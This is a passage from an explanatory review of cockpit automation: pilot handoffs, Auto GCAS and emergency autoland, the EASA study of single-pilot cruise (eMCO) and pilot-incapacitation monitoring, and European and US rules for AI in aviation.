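The claim that they increased workload rests on a statistical test that combined ten measures. The test found a difference between transparent and opaque sessions, but a difference in the combined measures does not necessarily mean that workload rose. Neither the NASA-TLX ratings nor the ratings the aviators gave during the sessions differed significantly between the two types of session.

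Of the ten measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning lights differed significantly between displays when tested separately. Both were better with the transparent display, according to the published averages. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the signs of these scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and the table above undoes that. They seem to have forgotten the reversal when they interpreted the results, which would make an improvement look like a decline.

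Projection averaged 0.63 with the transparent display and only 0.29 with the opaque one, yet they also write that opaque displays improved projection, and they use that claim to recommend opaque displays. At one point their conclusion instead credits transparency with supporting projection. The higher score with the transparent display may not mean much for flying, since one of the questions was about the time until the next workload prompt.

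Comprehension was the only measure of understanding that was worse with the transparent display. It fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when handoffs were forced, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 when they were voluntary. Pilots who could not refuse a handoff may have gained little from reading the reasons for it.

The comparison also varied more than transparency, because the transparent panel let aviators partly adjust how the controller made its decisions. The opaque display still had the switches, which gave aviators some information about what the automation was doing. The experiment therefore does not support hiding which tasks are automated, and only weakly supports hiding the reasons.

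#### Better trust or complacency?

The trust questionnaires showed no significant differences. The conclusion about trust depends mainly on where the aviators looked. With voluntary handoffs, they spent about half as much of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust.

Complacency would look the same. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to show whether people still notice when the automation is wrong. The Army automation was wrong quite often, because the researchers set it to score about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, slightly better than a novice. It gave some signs of its errors, such as static after a wrong radio setting, but the researchers don't report how many errors the aviators caught. The automation also never failed outright, so nobody had to take over in an emergency.

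The fuel automation's reliability also stayed constant, the condition in which people caught the fewest failures in the 1993 complacency experiment. Watching it less could have been a sensible use of attention or a mistake. A session in which it suddenly stopped working would have helped show which.

The simulator's simplicity limits all these findings. A handoff that works well for four short, repetitive tasks may not work for an approach through bad weather, and ten minutes is too short to reproduce the long quiet periods in which airline pilots lose track of a flight. The experiment supports asking pilots before changing their tasks, but does not settle how much information to show them.

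### Other ways to make handoffs safer

#### Returning a task for a while

Asking for consent does not help pilots who have stopped checking a task they handed over long ago, but giving the task back to them for a short time can. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, in which software monitored the engines. Partway through, the researchers had some participants monitor the engines by hand, then automated the task again. Those participants later caught more of the automation's failures than participants whose engine monitoring was automated throughout.

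The researchers tried returning the task to everyone in a group, and returning it only to those who had been monitoring poorly. Both helped. This matters for adaptive automation because returning the task to everyone on a fixed schedule needs no sensors.

The benefit lasted beyond the period of manual work, but a laboratory session can't show how often an airline pilot would need a reminder on a ten-hour flight. Every temporary return of a task to the pilot also adds two handoffs, and each handoff can confuse the pilot. A system that returned each of five tasks once an hour would add ten handoffs an hour.

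Returning tasks to the pilot is also hard to combine with voluntary handoffs. A complacent pilot has no reason to ask for a task back, so the system has to start the process. As a reasonable compromise, the system could propose returning the task within the next 15 minutes and let the pilot choose when. This would work much better in cruise than on approach.

#### Explanations on demand

An explanation that appears only when the pilot asks for it takes up no attention the rest of the time. Vogl and colleagues recommend this design, though they tested only a panel that was either always shown or never shown. But pilots have to suspect a problem before they ask. In the fuel example, a pilot who believes there are still five minutes to spare would have no reason to open a fuel page.

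It therefore seems best for the display to always show a short statement of the automation's current state and next action, and to show the longer explanation only when the pilot opens it. If the figure the pilot last saw is no longer correct, the display should show the change without the pilot having to request it.

#### Advance warning

A warning gives the pilot time to finish another task and look at the right instruments before taking over. The time needed depends on how much has changed. A pilot might take back a radio frequency in seconds but need a few minutes to understand a new route.

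The system can give advance warning only of handoffs it can predict. If it is due to return the fuel calculations to the pilot after a storm, it can alert the pilot five minutes ahead. When ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected without advance warning. Designers can't rely on such warnings for handoffs caused by sudden failures, which are also the hardest.

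#### Practising takeovers

Training can help with sudden failures because it prepares the pilot before the flight. Vogl and colleagues' review mentions the Apollo 11 Moon landing, in which training and a manual override of the automated system averted a possible disaster. Neil Armstrong had time to see where the automation was taking him and had prepared intensively for that landing. An airline pilot, however, might have to take over unexpectedly, years after last practising it.

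Practice should therefore include working out what the automation was doing, as well as flying by hand. If the instructor announces that the autopilot is about to fail, the pilot practises the flying but skips the diagnosis. Varied, unannounced failures would be a better test, provided they happen in a simulator.

### When the pilot cannot consent

All these remedies depend on a pilot who can respond. AIN (2026), citing the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that a passenger had to land a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest. A system that needed this pilot's permission to act would never have received it. Two systems already in service can act without permission.

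#### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, when G-forces drain blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that when the system predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't need to act but can override the system. According to Asia Times, the system returns control once the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

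In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 began falling towards the ground. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and started to pull up. The pilot then woke and pulled harder.

The F-16 system entered service in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because the pages were written at different times. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes another save, of an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented in June 2020.

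These counts are better evidence of benefit than anything yet available for systems that respond to workload. They don't come from an experiment, and a few of the pilots might have recovered unaided, but an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but that figure is an estimate, not a measured success rate.

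Other air forces want this protection. According to the *Liberty Times* (2026), Taiwan's government pressed the US Air Force to speed up work on its version after an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026. The Israeli newspaper *Maariv* (2026) reported in December that Israel had signed a contract to fit its F-16s with a system that takes control even if the pilot is unconscious.

Auto GCAS does not measure the pilot's state. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground, so a pilot who was able and intending to pull up should already have done so. The delay also keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. It can protect unconscious, disoriented and distracted pilots without telling them apart.

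#### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft, takes over for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts on the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for some time, or if the cabin loses pressure.

Regulators first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft, but only one activation in a real emergency had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). In September 2026, American and European regulators also approved emergency autoland for the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

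AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the one real use of Autoland, on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

Both pilots were conscious throughout and could have taken back control, but they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft and no explanation for the loss of pressure. They decided to leave the system on and watch it. The operator said the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems contributed to that decision.

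Meanwhile, Autoland was announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. A pilot in another aircraft heard a couple of calls from someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask, then nothing. ABC News (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Controllers closed the airport to other traffic and cleared the King Air to land on any runway.

It was sensible for the system to engage automatically, because lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they notice it. But loss of pressure is a sign of danger that doesn't prove the pilots are incapacitated. An announcement such as "automatic landing after loss of cabin pressure" would have been accurate whether or not they were conscious. A less rigid system might also have let the pilots handle the radio themselves while it flew the aircraft.

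A single success is weak evidence of Autoland's reliability in real emergencies. Even a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. For now, confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from testing and certification.

### What a system must know before it acts alone

Auto GCAS and Autoland act without consent because waiting could be fatal. To decide whether that is true, a system needs to know how long it has before serious harm becomes unavoidable, and how long it would take to get an answer from the pilot. It should ask first as long as

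time until harm > time to recover + time to ask and get an answer

Suppose a diving fighter is 12 seconds from the ground. Pulling out takes four seconds, and a pilot needs about five to hear a warning and respond. The system can wait for the pilot to respond if it gives the warning at least nine seconds before impact. After that it can still warn the pilot, but it has to pull up by itself when four seconds remain.

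In the storm diversion, by contrast, the system has time to prompt the pilot several times if an airport must be chosen within 15 minutes and the pilot needs two minutes to consider a proposal. High workload alone does not remove the need for consent, but it may be a good reason to simplify the question or wait until the pilot is less busy.

The system also needs to know how likely it is to be right. Acting alone is better on average than doing nothing if

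*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the pilot really needs the intervention, *B* is the benefit of intervening when they do, and *C* is the harm of intervening when they don't. Auto GCAS does well on all three. By the last few seconds *p* is close to 1, the benefit is a life and an aircraft, and the harm of a mistake is usually a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

Only about 16% of alarms from the hypothetical overload monitor in the section on sensors were correct. If the monitor took over a task at every alarm, each justified takeover would have to do more than five times as much good as each unjustified one did harm for the takeovers to be beneficial overall. That might be true of hiding a little clutter on a screen, but it is much less likely to be true of changing the aircraft's route.

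Before taking control, a system must be able to detect that the pilot is in trouble and to fly the aircraft better than the pilot can. The autopilot on Air France 447 could not have done better, because it lacked reliable airspeed data. A system that acts alone has to check its own sensors and recognise situations it can't handle. For example, an autoland system must account for the terrain, fuel and weather, and check that the runway is long enough.

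Finally, the automation needs a criterion for returning control. Auto GCAS can use altitude, since it only has to get the aircraft clear of the ground. But a safe altitude doesn't prove that the pilot is awake, and if they aren't, the aircraft may soon need another rescue. Autoland avoids the problem by continuing to a full stop unless someone takes over. A system that relieves an overloaded pilot mid-flight can't do that, so before returning a task it needs some evidence that the pilot is ready, such as a correct answer to a question about the task. Pressing a button to accept the task isn't enough, because a tired or confused pilot can still do that.

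## Can a monitoring system stand in for the second pilot, and what do regulators allow?

On an airliner today, the second pilot can notice that a colleague is in trouble, ask what is wrong and take over. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would remove this protection for part of the flight by letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. Sensors and software would have to replace that protection. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in June 2025, concluded that nobody could yet show eMCO to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

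### What eMCO would change

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The longest flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. With eMCO, two pilots might cover some of these flights without the extra pilots. Both would still be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, a more distant proposal, one pilot would fly the whole way alone.

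European guidance on "controlled rest" already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the cabin crew keep in frequent contact with the other pilot. The EASA study assumed that an eMCO pilot would be alone for longer, up to 150 minutes, and that the resting pilot might be outside the cockpit.

### What the second pilot supplies

Zon and Roelen examined 25 situations that a lone pilot might face, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. The most common problem was the lack of a cross-check. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether the pilot has entered the right altitude, but Zon and Roelen found no technology that could check every decision. In the storm example, a program could confirm the fuel calculation for airport A, but a colleague might also ask how many other flights were heading there. Some mistakes also can't be undone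 in time, such as responding to an engine fire by shutting down the wrong engine, which leaves the pilot without either engine.

The second pilot also shares the work. The manufacturers say the lone pilot would call the other one back when the workload became too high, but this help could arrive late. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can impair people for up to 35 minutes. In the storm diversion, the pilot had 15 minutes to choose an airport, so a colleague woken at the start might still be groggy when the time ran out.

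A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves far less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask within that time, and Zon and Roelen are unsure whether this is possible.

Third, a second pilot can take over if the first becomes incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident data from the 1980s. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases of incapacitation. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since accident records may leave out lone pilots who recovered and landed safely. The airline figures are still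 good evidence that a second pilot is an effective safeguard against incapacitation.

Medical standards for pilots depend on the protection a second pilot provides. A common rule allows a pilot about a 1% chance of incapacitation per year, or roughly one in a million per hour. It assumes that a second pilot reduces the accident risk by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. Roelen and colleagues conclude that EASA would need a new way of assessing medical risk before allowing eMCO. Existing rules would also bar pilots aged 60 to 64 from flying alone, along with younger pilots whose medical certificates require a co-pilot.

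### How well would a monitor have to work?

Incapacitation can be total or partial, and obvious or subtle. A seizure is easy to recognise, but a pilot who is short of oxygen, exhausted or severely depressed may keep talking and pressing buttons while making poor decisions.

The human benchmark comes from a 1971 simulator study in which Harper and colleagues had pilots feign subtle incapacitation. Their crewmates took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. So a second pilot does not notice immediately either, and may be asleep too. But a second pilot can notice a grey face or an odd remark, and then ask a question.

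Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. These are some of the options they and Zon and Roelen considered:

| Method | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the pilot's inputs | Long inactivity or illogical commands | A healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods in cruise |
| Camera on the eyes | Drowsiness and sleep | Sunglasses and changing light disturb it |
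| Heart-rate sensor | Cardiac arrest | Movement can cause false alarms |
| Button to press at intervals | Collapse and sleep | People can learn to press it automatically |
| Visits from cabin crew | Collapse and sleep | Slow, and cargo flights have no cabin crew |

Airbus tried the first method in the early 2000s, with a system that raised an alert when the crew stopped using the controls. A test with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably, and that the system might also need to track eye movements. Cabin crew visiting the cockpit would be slower than a second pilot to notice a collapse. If someone came every 15 minutes and the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times the human benchmark.

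Combining methods should help, but designers would still have to trade false alarms against missed cases. According to Roelen and colleagues, a system set to avoid false alarms can reliably detect that a pilot is asleep or dead only after several minutes.

They also propose a certification target that would treat failing to detect incapacitation as a "major" failure, which may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. How hard this target is to meet depends on the kind of incapacitation. Their upper estimate for sudden and complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 64 is about once in a million hours, so even a monitor that never worked would meet the target for those cases. Subtle incapacitation seems to be much more common. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about once every 435 hours, or 230 times in 100,000 hours, and a monitor could miss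 only one of those cases and still meet the target.

### What 6,300 pilots reported

Those survey figures warrant some caution. Roelen and colleagues sent the questionnaire through airlines and pilots' unions in late 2023 and received usable answers from 6,300 pilots. On average, the pilots reported taking control once every 10,000 hours because a colleague was totally incapacitated. The medical literature gives a rate of 0.45 per million hours for incapacitation from medical problems, so the survey's figure is more than 200 times as high.

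Part of the gap arises because many pilots counted falling asleep, which medical studies leave out. A few very high answers also raised the averages, with some pilots entering 999 for how often they had asked whether a colleague was fit to fly. Pilots with an incident to report may also have been more likely to finish the questionnaire, which another 4,646 people started but didn't complete. But even if subtle incapacitation is ten times rarer than the survey suggests, a monitor would still have to catch all but about one case in 23.

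The survey is more useful for showing what goes wrong. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. Many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so, and many blamed exhausting rosters. When asked what had made them doubt a colleague's fitness, 3,369 pilots mentioned closed eyes, 2,060 a lack of response and 1,943 inappropriate actions or reactions. A camera might recognise closed eyes, but recognising an inappropriate action requires some understanding of the flight.

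About three-quarters of the pilots had also experienced grogginess after waking in flight, and they estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

The study included two simulator experiments. The larger one, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left to rest and the other pilot, usually a first officer, continued alone until something went wrong. Once called, the captain had to wait 15 minutes before helping, to simulate recovery from sleep.

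The first scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires with a sick passenger. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times, reporting that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land.

One pilot, alone in the cockpit, headed for Lisbon after missing a notice that the airport had closed. When the captain returned, the crew reviewed the decision together, found the mistake and went to Faro instead, losing only a few minutes. Zon and Roelen use this case to show how vulnerable a single pilot's decisions are. But in another crew, the captain first chose Lisbon after returning to the cockpit, because he had missed the same notice. Two pilots can also overlook a closed airport, though they have more chances to catch the error.

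Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second call from the cabin, and five waited until the fourth. Zon and Roelen report that those who called early had a lower workload, but the individual ratings don't clearly support this. Average mental demand before the captain resumed duty was 3.9 out of 10 in both groups, and afterwards it was higher among those who had called early. Much of the early group's load came from one pilot, whose crew chose a very close airport and had to descend in a hurry. Calling for help early is still sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence that it reduces workload.

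The second scenario was harder. Over the North Atlantic, one hydraulic system overheated and another then lost its fluid. The pilots had to work through the checklists alone, and their median rating for mental demand was 7.9, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10.

The waiting period caused trouble in both scenarios. In 11 of the 18 flights, the captain began working before the 15 minutes were over. These captains had spent their "rest" awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, so the rule may have seemed pointless to them. Zon and Roelen expect poor compliance in real emergencies too, when a captain who feels awake will want to help.

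A lone first officer can either decide without a cross-check or lose time waiting for one. In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot diverted before the captain was available, and four of those crews later changed the decision. Others waited, including one who kept flying towards Iceland after the double hydraulic failure, despite automated advice to land as soon as possible and even though the British airports were getting farther away.

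The returning captains rated their situational awareness higher than the lone pilots did, with medians of 50 against 39 out of 70 in the medical scenario and 47 against 33 in the hydraulic one. Niedermeier and Buch take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly. However, nobody tested what either pilot knew, and the SART questionnaire they used subtracts demand from the score. The captains may have scored higher partly because they were mostly watching while the other pilot did the work.

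The experiment also had no flights with two pilots on duty throughout, so it cannot show whether problems would happen more often under eMCO than in an ordinary cockpit. It can show how eMCO might go wrong, which was its stated purpose.

### Five tired crews in an A320 simulator

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, studied fatigue and waking up. They planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five crews, for one visit each. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m., and at 6:30 a.m. the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

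For two crews, the rest period lasted the full 150 minutes. For the other three, the researchers ended it early by closing the destination airport, then set off an engine fire about four minutes after the first officer woke.

Zon and Roelen report that 80% of lone pilots had high levels of fatigue during the solo period. However, the pilots had slept only 3.6 hours on average beforehand, and the researchers did not allow them the coffee or food they would normally use to stay awake. The figure therefore can't predict how many eMCO pilots would be tired.

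Fatigue is also common with two pilots in the cockpit. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that led the EASA study, has separately studied ordinary airline flights. On night duties that covered the whole low point of the body clock, it found a 42% probability of high fatigue at the start of the descent. A fair test of eMCO would have to compare similarly rested pilots on similar flights, with and without a colleague beside them.

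Some of what the lone pilots described is more specific to eMCO. To avoid waking the sleeping pilot, they moved less and made fewer calls to the cabin and air traffic control than they would have liked. They were also reluctant to end the rest period, even when they realised the rules required it. Being considerate to a colleague may make it harder to stay alert and ask for help.

The woken crews responded to the fire about as fast as the rested ones. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. They took longer to clear the warning (6.1 minutes compared with 2.3), mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step was not urgent. With three crews in one group and two in the other, these averages can't rule out a serious effect. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit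 to help, so the captain did both pilots' tasks, successfully but with more effort.

The resting pilots did benefit, sleeping for 99 of the 130 minutes available in the uninterrupted flights. It is unknown whether eMCO would leave crews better rested overall, because each pilot rests while a colleague flies alone for a long period.

### EASA's conclusion

EASA states that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", taking current cockpit design as the reference and within the limits of the research. It lists five main concerns: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, cross-checks, and physical needs. A lone pilot can't leave the seat, yet healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

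The study's experiments were too small to estimate how many accidents eMCO would cause. The researchers also could not assess the equipment that manufacturers plan to add, because the manufacturers did not give them the details. The study leaves open whether a future cockpit with one pilot could be as safe as one with two. But under EASA's approach, those who want to remove a pilot have to show that the result is as safe, so missing evidence counts against the proposal.

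### The manufacturers and the unions

The manufacturers mainly argue that cruise is the quietest part of the flight and that aircraft can already handle several of its emergencies. Airbus has systems that begin an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure and that steer away from another aircraft on a collision course. It also says its newer autopilots are more robust against failures. Reuters reported in June 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working towards A350 flights with one pilot in cruise, which were then planned to begin in 2025.

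Some of this equipment would also make flying with two pilots safer. The case for using it to remove one pilot from the cockpit is partly economic, since fewer pilots could cover a long flight. Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit under the current limits on pilots' working hours, which eMCO alone would not change. Airlines would save money only if regulators also let two pilots work longer, on the grounds that each could rest on board.

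In 2023, two groups representing pilots' unions, the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA, joined the US Air Line Pilots Association in a campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. They argue that two rested and qualified pilots are an airliner's most important safety feature and that the push to remove one is about cost. The EASA study supports much of their case on cross-checking and incapacitation, but gives less support to the idea that technology could never be good enough.

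EASA now wants to develop the technology while keeping both pilots. Its "smart cockpit" would reduce workload and monitor the crew's performance, alertness and incapacitation. Manufacturers would first have to prove its benefit with data from normal two-pilot flights. This order is sensible because if the monitor misses a drowsy pilot, the colleague in the next seat can step in, and the airline learns how often the monitor fails.

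The timetable has slipped. In November 2022, Bloomberg reported that EASA thought eMCO flights could start in 2027. EASA's account of the finished study gives no date and places any new way of operating in the "longer term". EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) adds 12 rulemaking tasks, none of which is about flying with fewer pilots. One would require crew alerting systems on existing large aircraft to meet current standards as closely as possible, which would help today's two-pilot crews.

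### EASA's rules for AI

A smart cockpit would probably use machine learning, which ordinary certification handles poorly. Engineers can trace each line of conventional software to a requirement, but they can't do this for a model trained on recordings of drowsy pilots, because no line of its code defines drowsiness.

EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person by improving the information they receive or helping them choose. DLR's system for ranking diversion airports would fit here. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system can also make and carry out decisions while a person oversees it. An example would be a system that took over the fuel calculations and let the pilot take them back. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people have little or no direct oversight.

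An eMCO monitor could span this whole range. Warning a drowsy pilot is assistance, but controlling the aircraft while one pilot is unconscious and the other is asleep is much closer to Level 3. EASA's detailed guidance on machine learning, issued in 2024, covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover the function eMCO would need most if that function used AI. Emergency autoland already does something similar in small aircraft with conventional software.

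In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal, which is not binding, would ask developers to show that their training data suit the intended use, that the trained model performs reliably within defined conditions, and that people can understand and oversee it. It also covers ethical questions such as privacy. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

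### The approach in the United States

US federal regulations require at least two pilots on airline flights, so a better monitoring system would not by itself allow an airline to fly with one pilot.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for adapting existing certification methods step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA could test a learned drowsiness detector once. A detector that kept adjusting to each pilot might become more accurate, but it would no longer be the version the FAA had tested.

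The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and prefers to describe it as a tool for which people remain responsible, while EASA uses the term "teaming" for its second level. The practical difference may be small, since both want a human to stay in charge of such systems. But the FAA's wording is a useful caution in the debate about eMCO, where "replacing the second pilot" can suggest that one device would do everything a colleague does.

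### Monitoring pilots under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover detecting tiredness. The Act's introductory text says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect "the state of fatigue of professional pilots or drivers" to prevent accidents.

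Workload is less clear, because the Act mentions it neither as an emotion nor as a physical state. The natural reading is that workload is not an emotion, so a system that estimates only mental demand should fall outside the ban. Stress is closer to what the ban covers. It has physical signs, but a system that labels a pilot "anxious" or "frustrated" from their face or voice is inferring an emotion.

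The safety exception might cover such a system, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress at work from the exception. A monitor that checked for dangerous overload during a flight and then deleted the data would be much easier to justify than one that gave an airline monthly stress scores for its pilots. Even a permitted emotion recognition system counts as high-risk under the Act, and its operator must tell people that they are exposed to it.

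Fear can change the same body signals as workload, so a developer who claims to measure only workload should be able to show that the system does not also infer emotions, whatever the product is called.

Data protection law adds another limit. Roelen and colleagues argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and national confidentiality laws prohibit using individual medical data outside treatment and approved research. They say this might prevent any monitoring of vital signs with medical devices. That reading may be too strict, because the GDPR also has exceptions for explicit consent and for some duties under employment law. But consent is a weak basis if a pilot fears losing work by refusing.

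Aviation already has its own safety law, so the AI Act affects AI in the aircraft itself mostly indirectly, rather than by simply adding a second approval process. Under Article 108 of the Act, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight, and EASA designed its 2025 proposal to reflect them. The Act, including its ban on inferring emotions, could apply directly to a wristband or phone app that an airline gives its pilots, because these are not part of the certified aircraft.

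Many of these duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.
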